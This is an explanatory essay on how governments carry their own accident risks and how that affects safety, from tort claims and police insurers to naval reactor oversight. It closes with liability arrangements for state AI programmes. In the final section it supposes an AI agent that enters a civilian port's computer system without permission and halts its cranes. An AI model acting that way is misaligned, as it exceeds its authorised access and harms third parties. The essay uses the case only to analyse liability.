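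Other exceptions apply where insurance would save money or where the federal treasury wouldn't cover the loss. GAO's *District of Columbia–Purchase of Commercial Insurance Against Catastrophic Risks* (2002) let the city of Washington insure against disasters because the city had to pay for losses from its own revenue. It had set aside only $23.45 million for the year's larger settlements and judgments.

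Britain has much the same policy. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* says central government should not normally buy commercial insurance, because it can pool its own risks more cheaply. A Treasury minister gave the same reason in Parliament, saying that premiums across the whole government would probably exceed the claims insurers paid (Hansard, 1992). The Treasury's guidance allows insurance for boilers and lifts, partly because such insurance usually includes regular visits from an expert. The guidance also tells officials to count an insurer's advice on reducing losses as a possible benefit, although they may buy such advice separately.

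Local authorities, which have less money, commonly do insure. The Government Actuary's Department's *Seeking a better way for local government insurance* (2023) describes a mutual that the Local Government Association started as an alternative to commercial insurers. Laws that require private employers to insure may not apply to the state. Britain's compulsory insurance law for workplace injuries, for instance, does not bind the Crown.

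### A claim against the United States

Suppose the US Army owns a refrigerated warehouse, and ammonia escapes because one of its civilian engineers left a safety valve shut. Under sovereign immunity, the neighbors who fall ill can sue the government only if it has agreed to be sued. Before 1946, people harmed by federal employees usually had to persuade Congress to pass a private bill compensating them. The Federal Tort Claims Act now lets many such victims sue. *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (Contino and Kuersten, 2023) explains the terms for Congress.

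Before suing, the residents must send the Army a written claim for a specific sum within two years. The Army can settle or refuse. If it refuses, they have six months to sue in federal court. If it doesn't decide within six months, they can treat the delay as a refusal. They sue the United States rather than the engineer, whom the Act protects from personal liability for mistakes at work. The government can't recover the money from him afterwards.

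The court then applies the law of the state where the accident happened, much as it would to a private company. But it cannot award punitive damages or hold the government strictly liable for a dangerous activity, so the residents must prove that somebody was careless. If a contractor ran the plant, the Act generally wouldn't make the government pay for the contractor's negligence.

The discretionary function exception would probably cause the residents the most trouble. It protects a decision if federal rules left the official a choice and the choice involved public policy. In *Rich v. United States*, a prisoner stabbed by gang members argued that officials should have housed him separately. He lost because the rules let officials weigh several factors. In *Berkovitz v. United States*, the plaintiff allegedly caught polio from a vaccine. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because the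 law required officials to obtain certain test data before licensing the vaccine, and they allegedly had not.

The residents could sue if an Army regulation ordered engineers to test the valve every month and the engineers skipped a test, but probably not if the regulation told the base commander to balance the cost of testing against the base's other needs. An agency that turns good safety practice into firm orders therefore exposes the government to more claims than one that issues loose guidance, which gives agencies a reason to keep their guidance loose.

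Government lawyers have used this exception to defeat claims over radiation, asbestos and Agent Orange, a herbicide the American military sprayed in Vietnam. The Institute for Justice's *Federal Tort Claims Act* argues that courts have stretched the exception beyond what Congress intended. The institute brings such cases itself, but Contino and Kuersten cite a commentator who calls the exception the broadest in the Act.

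Other exceptions matter more to armed forces:

- Combat: the government does not pay for claims that arise from combatant activities in time of war. A court used this exception to reject the claim of a sergeant who blamed his child's birth defects on toxins and medication from his service in the 1991 Gulf War.
- Harm abroad: the government does not pay for an injury suffered in a foreign country, even if the mistake happened in the United States. A family lost on this ground after Air Force officials in California approved their move to a base in Spain with poor medical facilities, where their daughter was injured at birth.
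- Military service: under *Feres v. United States* (1950), members of the armed forces usually can't sue over injuries connected with their service. One of the original claims concerned a towel that an Army surgeon had left in a soldier's stomach.

Congress can allow lawsuits against the government that would otherwise be barred. In 2022 it let people who had been exposed to contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina, sue for the harm it caused. Without such a law, victims of some military accidents have no legal claim that an insurer or a treasury would have to pay.

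### Who gets the bill

Suppose the residents overcome all these obstacles and win $120 million. The money comes from the Judgment Fund, which Congress created in 1956 to avoid voting separately on each lost lawsuit. The Fund has no annual limit. It pays final judgments, and settlements of actual or imminent lawsuits, when no other public money is legally available for them, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

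Agencies have to repay the Judgment Fund only for contract disputes and for cases involving discrimination or retaliation against federal staff and whistleblowers, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Reimbursing the Judgment Fund*. They do not have to repay it for claims over injuries to the public.

| Claim | Who pays first | What the agency repays |
|---|---|---|
| Injury or damage, settled for $2,500 or less | The agency | Nothing more |
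| Injury or damage, larger settlement or court judgment | Judgment Fund | Nothing |
| Contract dispute | Judgment Fund | The full amount |
| Discrimination or whistleblower case | Judgment Fund | The full amount |

The Army would therefore pay for a dented car from its own budget but not for the ammonia leak. For large injury claims, it is like the agency in the earlier model whose losses a central fund paid. The $2,500 threshold (Taxpayers for Common Sense, *Understanding the Judgment Fund*, 2026) is even weaker than a deductible, because the Fund pays all of a larger settlement, not just the part above $2,500.

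Making agencies repay may not be enough to change their behaviour, because an agency is unlikely to change much over a bill that is trivial or that it can leave unpaid. GAO's *The Judgment Fund* (2008) examined both kinds of claim that agencies must repay. In discrimination and whistleblower cases from 2004 to 2006, they repaid 99% of $45.1 million. Payments averaged only about $72,000, and officials at the seven agencies GAO visited saw no substantial effect on their budgets or operations. In contract cases, where payments averaged $2.1 million, agencies had repaid only about half of roughly $1 billion. Some had failed to get the money from Congress. GAO relied on interviews to assess the effects, so officials may have overlooked some.

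Payments from the Fund are also left out of the yearly debate over agencies' budgets. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a campaign group, counts about $60 billion in payments between 2008 and 2025. It has criticised the Trump administration for using the Fund in 2026 to buy back offshore wind leases in four deals worth about $1.9 billion, although nobody had sued.

A British department is more likely to bear the cost of an accident. *Managing Public Money* says departments should normally pay claims from their existing budgets, so a £10 million claim leaves a department £10 million less for other work. But the word "normally" allows the Treasury to help with a very large claim, and the department pays only after somebody has been hurt.

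### Charging public bodies in advance

A government can also price its agencies' risks before anything goes wrong. In Britain, a central government body that self-insures must include a notional premium in its costs when it sets the fee for a service. Guidance from the Scottish Government bases such premiums on the average cost of losses over several years. The premium makes the fee more realistic, but the agency doesn't pay it to anyone who might inspect the agency.

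Australia's Comcover, an insurance fund that the Department of Finance has run since 1998, collects real money. Federal departments and agencies pay it a yearly contribution based on their size and activities and on their past claims. An invented example shows how actuaries usually combine the two. Suppose departments of a certain size and type average $4 million in claims a year, but one of them has averaged $6 million. If the actuaries give its own record a weight of 30%, they expect

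0.7 × $4 million + 0.3 × $6 million = $4.6 million.

A larger department's record would get more weight, because chance affects it less. A department that prevented accidents would pay less in later years, though it wouldn't keep the whole saving.

Comcover has also surveyed its members about how they manage risk, and for years it gave those with good scores a discount of up to about 10%. Members largely assessed themselves, so the discount rewarded good procedures more than fewer accidents. The Department of Defence belongs to Comcover, which shows that a government can charge a military organisation for its ordinary risks. But the scheme is meant for losses such as damaged buildings and injured visitors rather than combat losses such as sunk warships.

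England's Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts pays when patients sue over treatment in the National Health Service (NHS). NHS Resolution, the public body that runs the scheme, bases each hospital trust's contribution on its services, staff and claims record. Maternity care is especially expensive to cover because a baby who suffers brain damage may need care for life.

The scheme collects roughly what it expects to pay out each year, not the eventual cost of that year's mistakes. If a hospital injures a baby in 2026, the family may not win compensation until the 2030s, and the payments may continue for decades. The managers who ran the unsafe ward may have left long before the hospital's contribution reflects the claim.

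Discounts can reward precautions sooner. Until 2014, assessors checked hospitals against written safety standards and took 10%, 20% or 30% off the contribution, depending on the level a hospital reached. Since 2018, trusts have paid an extra 10% on the maternity part of their contribution. A trust gets this money back, plus a share of what other trusts forfeit, if its board certifies that it has completed ten safety actions, such as reviewing babies' deaths properly and training staff for emergencies. A trust with a £10 million maternity contribution has £1 million at stake within a year. The effect on the safety of births depends partly on how accurate the board's certificate is.

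The clinical scheme covers NHS care but not the armed forces' other activities, and Britain has no equivalent of Comcover that charges all its departments for their risks. Its defence ministry once bought some commercial insurance, which covered injuries to its employees and motor accidents involving other people, according to a prime ministerial answer in Hansard (1989). The Government Actuary's Department's *The changing face of public sector insurance* (2020) says its actuaries now price risks for government and design schemes that encourage public bodies to reduce them.

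An internal insurer can copy a private insurer's prices and discounts, but it can less easily refuse a client. NHS Resolution can't close a county's only maternity ward by withholding cover, and Comcover can't shut down the Department of Defence that way. *Managing Public Money* acknowledges that the public sector sometimes has to accept remote but serious risks that a private firm could avoid.

### When insurers leave a war zone

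Governments have also taken over risks that private insurers no longer wanted. When war began in Europe in 1914, the cost of insuring ships against attack rose so sharply that American exporters struggled to move their goods. In September, Congress created the Bureau of War Risk Insurance in the Treasury Department and gave it $5 million to cover losses of American ships and cargoes. The bureau based its premiums on the danger and eventually made a profit of roughly $17 million on its marine business.

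Insurance did not always persuade shipowners to sail. In February 1917, after Germany announced that its submarines would sink merchant ships without warning, some American owners kept their ships in port. They could still buy government insurance, but they waited for the government to arm the ships.

A similar problem arose in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days, at least three tankers had been damaged, a seafarer had died and 150 ships were stranded (Chow and Lerh, 2026, *Ship War Risk Insurance Canceled After Iran Strikes*). Several protection and indemnity clubs, the mutuals through which shipowners insure their liabilities, issued 72-hour cancellation notices (Schuler, 2026, *Gulf War Risk Insurance Pulled as Reinsurers Exit*). Such clubs insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going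 tonnage. Traffic through the strait fell by 94%, according to Argus Media.

The cancellations showed shipowners that the old premium no longer matched the danger, but ships could still get cover at some price. Daily Sabah's *Ship insurers weigh war risks for critical but perilous Gulf route* quotes an industry body as saying that insurers cancel in order to reassess the risk and "reinstate that cover at adjusted terms". According to gCaptain, a shipping news site, the head of the Lloyd's Market Association said that London insurers were still offering cover to ships whose owners considered the voyage safe. A later commentary on gCaptain blamed the clubs' cancellations on their reinsurers, which had lost money in the Red Sea for two years and had to meet strict capital rules. The cancellations therefore reflected reinsurers' shortage of capital as well as the danger from missiles.

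On 3 March President Trump ordered the US International Development Finance Corporation, a government investment agency, to provide insurance "at a very reasonable price", according to S&P Global. He also promised naval escorts. The agency's plan provided for $20 billion of reinsurance, with the American insurer Chubb selling the policies to shipowners. S&P Global's *Marine insurers seek solutions as Gulf shipping threats evolve* (2026) reported that the industry responded cautiously and that many doubted convoys could stop drones and missiles.

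The price of such an offer determines how it affects the warning. Suppose a $100 million tanker has a 2% chance of being destroyed on the voyage, so expected claims are $2 million. If reinsurers' lack of capital pushes the private premium up to $4 million, an owner who would earn $3 million from the trip keeps the ship in port. A government that charges $2 million makes the trip profitable and still makes the owner pay for the danger. If it charges $500,000, even an owner who would earn only $1 million will sail, and taxpayers will cover the other $1.5 million of expected loss.

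A government may have good reason to subsidise the voyage if the oil matters more to the public than to the tanker's owner. But the crew faces the same 2% risk whatever the premium. The law firm Anderson Kill, which represents policyholders, noted that press reports in March described danger to crews, not the price of insurance, as the main deterrent.

The government could replace some of the lost warning by setting conditions, such as insuring only escorted ships. Anderson Kill's *DFC Reinsurance in the Gulf Potentially Significant But Not a Cure all* notes that Chubb offered cover only under certain conditions, but that nobody had explained which ships qualified. The share of each loss that Chubb would bear also matters. In 1914 the British government reinsured 80% of its shipowners' war risks and left the other 20% with their mutual clubs, so the clubs still lost money whenever a member's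 ship sank.

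## Safety in public bodies that carry their own risk

If insurers make their clients safer, public bodies that buy insurance should have fewer accidents than similar bodies that pay their own claims. Nobody seems to have tested this cleanly, partly because self-insured bodies tend to be much larger than insured ones. The closest evidence comes from American police forces, because small towns generally buy insurance against police misconduct lawsuits and the biggest cities generally do not.

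### What police insurers demand

The law professor John Rappaport interviewed more than 30 people, including insurers, lawyers and police chiefs, for *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017). Insurance policies for police often cover punitive damages and even deliberate acts such as assault, which creates a serious risk of moral hazard. Insurers respond by helping departments write rules, including rules on strip searches and the use of force. They also audit the departments they cover and pay for training, including simulators that few small departments could afford. In his summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016), Rappaport mentions an insurer that sent representatives incognito to bars where police officers drink, to listen to the gossip.

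Some insurers have pressed towns to dismiss officers. In 2010 the mayor of Rutledge, Tennessee, said he had to fire the police chief because the town might otherwise lose its liability cover. In St. Ann, Missouri, the police department faced a higher premium. Its chief agreed in 2019 to ban high-speed chases over traffic offences and minor crimes, according to the National Criminal Justice Association's summary of a Washington Post report. He said he would otherwise have had to cut 10 officers from a department of 48 to pay for the insurance. Unlike a nuclear power station, the department could not ignore a somewhat higher premium.

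If a town won't cooperate, the insurer can stop covering it. Maywood, a small city near Los Angeles, closed its police department in 2010 after losing its cover, and the county sheriff took over. Law360's *When Cops Get Sued, Can Insurers Force Reforms?* notes that the closure solved the city's insurance problem but not its problems with justice. Because Los Angeles County self-insures, Maywood's policing passed to a force that no outside insurer supervises.

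Insurers have the least influence over the smallest and largest police forces. A village pays too little in premiums to cover inspections, and some village policies have no deductible. A big city has enough claims for an insurer to study, but it usually self-insures. Some big cities may hire their own staff to do the safety work an insurer would do, while others pay claims as they arrive. Nobody seems to know how many do each. Rappaport suggests that states could require a city either to buy insurance or to prove that it has an adequate programme for preventing losses.

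Rappaport's interviews show that insurers changed police rules and personnel, but not that they reduced misconduct. In an interview about the research, University of Chicago Law School's *John Rappaport on “How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police”*, the interviewer says there is too little data to prove an effect on claims. In the same interview, Rappaport says an insurer may benefit in a particular case if nobody discovers what an officer did.

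Insurers have particular trouble with wrongful convictions, because the victim may spend more than a decade in prison before suing. Recording interrogations helps prevent false confessions, but Rappaport knew of no insurer that charged police forces more if they didn't record interrogations.

Insurers may also resist reforms whose effects they can't predict. In 2020, activists in Culver City, California, wanted to halve the police budget and send unarmed staff to some emergencies. The city's insurance broker warned that the city might then be unable to buy cover, and the city raised the police budget by 6% the following year. O'Rourke, Binder and Su argue in *Insurance Risk and Democratic Police Reform* that insurers care more about whether losses are predictable than whether they are low, because they can charge for a steady level of misconduct but not for an untried system. The city might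 have rejected the plan anyway, and unarmed staff could get hurt. But a city that follows its insurer's advice may keep a dangerous practice because the insurer can predict what it will cost.

### Whose budget pays for police misconduct

Police officers pay almost none of the money that victims win in civil rights cases. In earlier research on 81 agencies, the law professor Joanna Schwartz found that officers had paid 0.02% of more than $735 million over six years. Many scholars assumed that police departments also paid nothing, because the money came from a city's general funds, and some proposed charging the departments instead.

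Schwartz (2016) checked this assumption in *How Governments Pay* by requesting records from 140 jurisdictions and contacting dozens of officials. She obtained usable information from 100 jurisdictions.

| | Larger agencies | Smaller agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Agency contributes to payouts or premiums | 36 | 14 |
| Central funds pay everything | 26 | 24 |
| Total | 62 | 38 |

Half the agencies therefore contributed something, but contributing did not always leave them with less money for other things. Suppose a city gives its police $10 million a year for lawsuits. If the department spends only $7 million, it can't use the other $3 million for anything else, and if it needs $14 million, the city pays the extra $4 million. Either way, the department pays millions from its own budget but has as much left for officers and cars as if nobody had sued. Schwartz found several agencies with arrangements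 like this.

Some small departments that contributed nothing toward the cost of claims had much more at stake, because their town's insurer could demand changes or withdraw coverage. Charging an agency for its accidents may achieve little if the agency can pass the cost back to the government.

Schwartz found little evidence on whether financial pressure improves police conduct. Some officials said the cost of lawsuits made them reduce risks, while others said they would have done so anyway. Their answers don't show how either group would have behaved under a different budget.

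### A city that changed its cover

*Municipal Liability Insurance as Police Oversight* (Clark, 2026) provides a rare statistical test. Vallejo, a California city with a troubled police department, had belonged for decades to a pool that based members' contributions mainly on payroll. In the 2017 financial year, Vallejo's liabilities reached 266% of the expected level. The pool's directors voted to raise the amount the city paid before cover began from $500,000 to $2.5 million. Vallejo left in July 2018 and obtained cover through another organisation, with a $2 million deductible. Its contribution rose from about $392,000 to $853,000 in the first year and $2.4 million by 2023–24. The city also created a risk manager post.

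Clark used records from 893 other Californian agencies to estimate how many violent crimes Vallejo's police would have cleared without the change. Before it, they cleared about 34 a month, counting a crime as cleared when they made an arrest and the case went to prosecutors. From the eighth month after the change, they cleared roughly 30 more a month than the estimate. Clark then repeated the calculation for 248 other agencies as though each had changed its insurance. Only one, Fresno, had a larger apparent gain, so the result is unlikely to be an ordinary fluctuation.

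However, a department can solve crimes without treating people lawfully, and Clark had no monthly data on misconduct. The city's figures show that outside complaints against officers fell from 34 in 2018 to 11 in 2019, while investigations the department began itself rose from 6 to 12. These numbers are encouraging but too small to prove much.

Part of the gain in cleared crimes may reflect more crime. Clark's estimates for the eighth to twelfth months imply an average of 22 extra cleared crimes a month, but also 10 extra reported crimes, both with wide margins of error. His estimates for reported crime stop after a year, before the largest gains in clearances. Vallejo had also done unusually badly in the year before the switch, so it might have recovered without new insurance. In February 2019, the month the sustained improvement began, its officers shot and killed Willie McCoy, who had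 been asleep in his car. The public outcry gave the department another reason to change.

Vallejo's case also doesn't show that private insurers do better than public ones, because California's public agencies had set up the organisation the city joined, and its old pool had tried to quintuple its deductible. The biggest change was in how much of its own claims the city had to pay. The same kind of change is also the most likely reason that Michigan's fuel tanks leaked less.

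### Patients who cannot sue

If lawsuits make hospitals safer, patients who can't sue should receive worse care. The *Feres* rule made this testable. It stopped members of the American armed forces from suing over treatment in military hospitals, but their spouses and children could sue those hospitals, and both groups could sue civilian hospitals.

Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference in *Defensive Medicine* (2019). They compared the gap in treatment between soldiers and their relatives at military hospitals with the same gap at civilian hospitals, because soldiers are generally fitter and a direct comparison of the two groups would have been misleading. They also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which sent patients to civilian doctors for reasons unrelated to their health.

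They found that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, without measurably worse results for patients. The evidence, which they call suggestive, implies that doctors order some tests and treatments mainly to protect themselves. It also counts against the claim that safety always suffers when victims lose the right to sue. Cohen and Dehejia found that safety did suffer when drivers were covered by no-fault laws, but doctors, unlike drivers, have colleagues and supervisors who may notice a mistake.

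A small increase in fatal mistakes would be hard to detect in this study, because most soldiers are young and few die in hospital. The same doctors also treated soldiers' relatives, who could sue, and may have kept many of the same habits for both groups. The study therefore can't show how a hospital would behave if none of its patients could sue.

When a relative won a case, the Treasury paid, not the doctors or their hospitals. Yet the doctors apparently spent more on patients who could sue, presumably to avoid the ordeal of a lawsuit and an official review of their work. A claim can therefore influence public employees even when somebody else pays it.

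In 2019 Congress let service members seek compensation from the Defense Department for malpractice, though still not in court. The department can pay up to $100,000 of a claim, and the Treasury pays the rest.

### Public utilities and their regulators

In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private owners under the same environmental laws, using the air pollution records of power plants and hospitals from 2000 to 2011 and the drinking-water records of utilities from 2010 to 2013.

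Publicly owned power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to break air pollution rules, and 20% more likely to commit the violations regulators considered most serious. Public water utilities had 14% more violations of health standards. When a power plant or hospital broke the rules, regulators were 20% less likely to fine it if it was public.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute this to the political risks public managers face. A private utility that needs a new filter can often recover the cost from its customers, with its regulator's approval. A city utility's managers may have to ask elected officials to raise voters' water bills, but can also ask politicians to press the regulator for leniency. The regulator can hardly close a city's only waterworks, and a fine would take money from the residents it is trying to protect.

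The study is about regulation, not insurance, and ownership was not randomly assigned. A city may own a waterworks because no company wanted it, and the statistical adjustments for size and other differences can't capture everything. But an internal insurer would face the same difficulties as the regulator, because it would have to charge a public body that can't close and whose managers can appeal to politicians, much as universities won exemptions from fines for nuclear safety violations.

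### Discounts for English hospitals

England's clinical negligence scheme has tried to reward precautions since the 1990s. In *Liability, Insurance and Medical Practice* (2007), Paul Fenn, Alastair Gray and Neil Rickman found that hospitals facing higher expected costs from negligence claims used some diagnostic scans more often. This shows that a charge inside the public sector can change how hospitals practise. However, the military study suggests that some extra tests protect the doctor more than the patient.

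In *The Impact of Risk Management Standards on Patient Safety*, Fenn and colleagues later found that hospitals that reached higher levels of the scheme's standards, and so earned larger discounts, tended to have fewer infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. But this may be because better-run hospitals found it easier both to pass the assessments and to control infection. The government had also told hospitals in 2004 to halve their MRSA rates, which gave them a strong reason to improve regardless of the discount.

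The newer maternity discount is harder to judge because hospitals across England joined at about the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group. It has also gone to at least one dangerous hospital. In 2018 the Shrewsbury and Telford trust received almost £1 million after its board certified that it had completed the ten safety actions. The managers who supplied the evidence for the certificate also stood to gain from it. Inspectors rated the trust inadequate later that year, and it eventually had to return the money. In 2022 an independent review led by the midwife Donna Ockenden concluded that about 200 babies who died over roughly two decades might have survived with better care.

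### Submarines without an insurer

The US Navy's nuclear reactors have a much better record, although no insurer covers them. Under a 1974 law, the Treasury pays for damage if a warship's reactor has an accident, except in combat. An office called Naval Reactors controls the reactors from design to disposal.

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme in the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. President Reagan set out its powers in an executive order, which Congress later made permanent. The director is normally a four-star admiral who serves an eight-year term and reports to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. The programme's office sets technical standards, trains crews and helps decide who may operate a reactor. Its representatives work in shipyards and laboratories and report directly to headquarters. Examiners regularly test each ship's crew, and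 crews that fail may have to stop operating the reactor until they improve.

The programme reports more than 7,000 years of reactor operation without an accident that harmed the public or the environment. Nuclear insurers once put the risk of a serious accident at a commercial plant at 1 in 400 a year. At that rate, 7,000 years of reactor operation would produce about 17 serious accidents. The comparison is rough because naval reactors are smaller and often run at low power. The programme also compiles its own safety record, but in 1991 congressional auditors, who had often criticised the Department of Energy's other nuclear sites, found no significant safety deficiencies at the Naval Reactors laboratories they reviewed.

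The Soviet navy was also backed by its government and had no insurer, but its reactors had several serious accidents. A cooling failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961 killed eight men within weeks, and an explosion during refuelling killed ten at Chazhma Bay in 1985. Government ownership alone therefore can't explain the American navy's record. American technology can't explain it either, since an Army reactor in Idaho killed its three operators in 1961 when one of them pulled a control rod out too far.

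Submarines powered by Naval Reactors could still be lost. In April 1963, USS Thresher sank during a deep dive with 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe had probably burst and let in water, after which the reactor shut down and the crew could not surface. In an earlier test of some of the submarine's pipe joints, about 14% were below standard, but the shipyard did not check the rest.

Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme to keep water out of submarines and help them surface if it gets in. A shipyard must keep written proof, such as a test result, that each critical part meets the standard. The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule cannot relax the technical requirements without approval from a separate engineering authority. A separate safety office audits the evidence, and the submarine can't go to sea for normal diving until the Navy certifies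 it.

The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have full certification under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program. These totals exaggerate SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the early losses involved primitive boats. Only three of the 16 sank after the Second World War, one after a fire and another after a collision, neither of which SUBSAFE was designed to prevent. In 2012, a shipyard worker set a fire that damaged USS Miami so badly that the Navy scrapped it.

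Both programmes have also missed serious cheating. In 2014 the Navy removed at least 34 sailors from its nuclear programme over a ring that had shared exam answers for about seven years. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls. SUBSAFE's auditors relied on such test results. A colleague at the foundry discovered the fraud.

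### Do governments care about paying?

In *Making Government Pay* (2000), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued that officials respond to votes rather than money. A company's owners lose profit when it pays damages, but a government can pass the cost on to taxpayers.

Suppose a city of 100,000 taxpayers uses an aggressive policing tactic that is worth $50 a year to each of 60,000 residents, or $3 million in all. The tactic does $4 million of harm to a few hundred others. A company with the same gains and costs would stop if it had to pay for the harm. If the city compensates the victims in full, each taxpayer pays $40, so the 60,000 are still $10 better off each and can outvote everyone else. Compensation could also help keep the tactic in place, since victims who receive money have less reason to campaign against it.

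On this view, charging an agency a realistic premium would not reliably make it safer, because the charge matters only if it also causes political damage. Lawrence Rosenthal replied in *A Theory of Governmental Damages Liability* (2007) that it usually does, because money that goes to victims is no longer available for the tax cuts and popular services politicians want. Myriam Gilles argued in *In Defense of Making Government Pay* (2001) that lawsuits also uncover information and show who was at fault, which can hurt officials no matter who pays.

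Each argument fits some of the evidence. Rosenthal seems right about St. Ann, where a higher premium would have meant the chief lost a fifth of his officers. Levinson's argument is more convincing for a national government or a big city that reimburses its police, because the people who caused the harm may never notice the payment. The military doctors' behavior supports Gilles, since they reacted to possible lawsuits that would have cost them no money. Police insurers also use political channels. One told Rappaport that if a department ignored his advice, he would call the city manager and hope the manager then called the police chief.

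### Who can stop the work

Other American government programmes had the same treasury behind them as the nuclear submarines, but much worse safety records. In 2017 two destroyers based in Japan, USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships, killing 17 sailors. Congressional auditors found that 37% of the training certificates for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June 2017. Commanders had kept granting exceptions because they needed the ships at sea.

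The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia found that NASA's shuttle programme controlled its own safety requirements and exceptions to them while also being responsible for cost and schedule. The board recommended an independent technical authority and cited the US Navy's Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE programmes as examples.

| Programme | Who could refuse to let work go ahead | Record |
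|---|---|---|
| Naval reactors | A director with an eight-year term and his own inspectors | No known reactor accident that harmed the public |
| Submarines under SUBSAFE | Engineers and auditors outside the project | No certified submarine lost |
| Destroyers in Japan | Commanders who also had to supply ships | 17 deaths in two collisions in 2017 |
| Space shuttle | Managers who also had to meet the schedule | 14 deaths in two accidents over 135 flights |

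In the two safer programmes, people who were not responsible for the schedule could refuse approval and had to examine the evidence themselves. The Shrewsbury maternity unit lacked this independent review of the evidence because its own board certified its work. A regulator of a public waterworks may have good evidence but can't credibly threaten to shut it down.

The nuclear navy also had a lot to lose, since a serious accident could have closed foreign ports to its ships and turned Congress against the programme. Its leaders therefore had reason to treat one crew's carelessness as a threat to the whole fleet. American nuclear utilities came to see carelessness at a single plant in much the same way after Three Mile Island. A town that might lose its police force has a similar reason to worry about one officer's conduct, but the people who run a large city's police rarely face such a threat.

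These programmes are famous because they succeeded, so there may be less admired safety offices with similar powers and poor results. Submarines are also few and change slowly, and the Navy has been willing to spend heavily on them. Even SUBSAFE needed strengthening in the mid-1980s, when the Navy gave its safety office more independence after a review of whether the programme's discipline had slipped.

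An internal authority also depends on the government it restrains. Congress wrote Naval Reactors' powers into law, so a Navy secretary who wants a ship sooner can't simply remove them. Most safety offices have no such protection, and a senior official can overrule them or cut their budget.

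## What changes when a state runs the AI programme

A government can buy an AI system from a company, hire a company and promise to pay for its accidents, or have public employees build the system. An outside insurer may have a lot of money at stake in the first case but usually has none in the last. Governments used all three arrangements in 2025 and 2026. The public documents cover data security in far more detail than compensation for people the systems might harm.

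### Who pays in three kinds of programme

Suppose a defence ministry uses an AI agent to plan fuel deliveries. The agent enters a civilian port's computer system without permission and stops the cranes for a week, which costs local businesses $2 billion.

If the ministry bought the agent from a company, the businesses could sue that vendor, unless a court let it share the government's immunity. The Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as vendors in July 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each contract is capped at $200 million (Mondaq, *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*). The Intercept, a news site, sued to obtain records of these companies' military work (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). OpenAI's full contract is still not public.

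The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, has published a draft of its own terms. The March 2026 version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would make a vendor pay to remove its system if an agency ended the contract because the system was untruthful or politically biased. The draft doesn't require insurance or mention compensation for outsiders. A June revision narrowed the vendor's liability to cases where it fails to fix the problem after a written warning, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Ordinary liability law would therefore probably decide the port's claim.

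The Energy Department's Genesis Mission relies mostly on contractors. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade with AI (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026), and its first year included 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The mission brings together 17 national laboratories, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons handles its classified AI work (Jamison, *The Genesis Mission*, 2026). Contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories.

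The department's nuclear indemnity wouldn't apply to a port shutdown. But its standard contract terms generally reimburse laboratory operators for claims that insurance doesn't cover, unless senior managers acted in bad faith. If one of these laboratories had built the agent, its operator would probably lose little money, though individual contracts may differ.

The Pentagon can make a broader promise for dangerous work, usually through *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), a clause in the federal purchasing rules (FAR). The government pays outsiders' claims for death, injury and lost or damaged property if insurance doesn't pay them and the contract defines the risk as "unusually hazardous" or nuclear. The contractor pays its own deductible, and the government won't cover the gap if the contractor later reduces its insurance. The government pays outsiders' claims even when the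 contractor's senior managers caused the harm deliberately.

According to GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2024), contractors asked parts of the Pentagon for such indemnities about 348 times from 2008 to 2022. Officials approved at least 328 of the requests, and auditors could not confirm that any were refused. The government paid no claims in that period, but nobody knows how much it might owe. The indemnities need no dollar limit, and Congress stopped requiring reports on them in 1998.

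No public document appears to show that an AI developer has received this indemnity. The risk of a rogue agent might not qualify, because the rules don't define an unusually hazardous risk, and a definition that Congress wrote for a separate report lists physical dangers such as explosions and toxic releases. Defence contractors told GAO they were unsure whether the Pentagon would cover new technologies and cyber risks.

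Federal employees run the remaining Genesis laboratory, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. If they had built the agent, the businesses would have to claim against the United States, and the Judgment Fund would pay any large award. Switzerland also has a public AI programme, in which two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released an open language model, Apertus, in September 2025. Its licence disclaims liability, and its usage policy requires users to protect the universities against other people's claims, but an injured outsider hasn't agreed to those terms. Under Swiss law, public institutions are generally liable for harm their staff unlawfully cause in official work, and the federal government pays what an institution can't. Nobody seems to have tested whether this applies to an open AI model.

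### Which of the insurer's tools survive

The table compares what would happen to an insurer's tools in each arrangement. Most entries are inferences from contract terms and other industries, because no major accident has tested these AI programmes.

| Tool | Vendor with its own insurance | Contractor with an indemnity | State laboratory | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Weak, because the vendor can sell without cover | Weak, because the state can take over the risk | None | A body with power to stop work |
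| Risk-based price | Small compared with revenue | Only on the insured part, and the state may pay it | None | A charge to the agency's budget |
| Conditions | A few, mostly in specialist policies | Mostly the state's contract terms | Internal rules | Binding technical standards |
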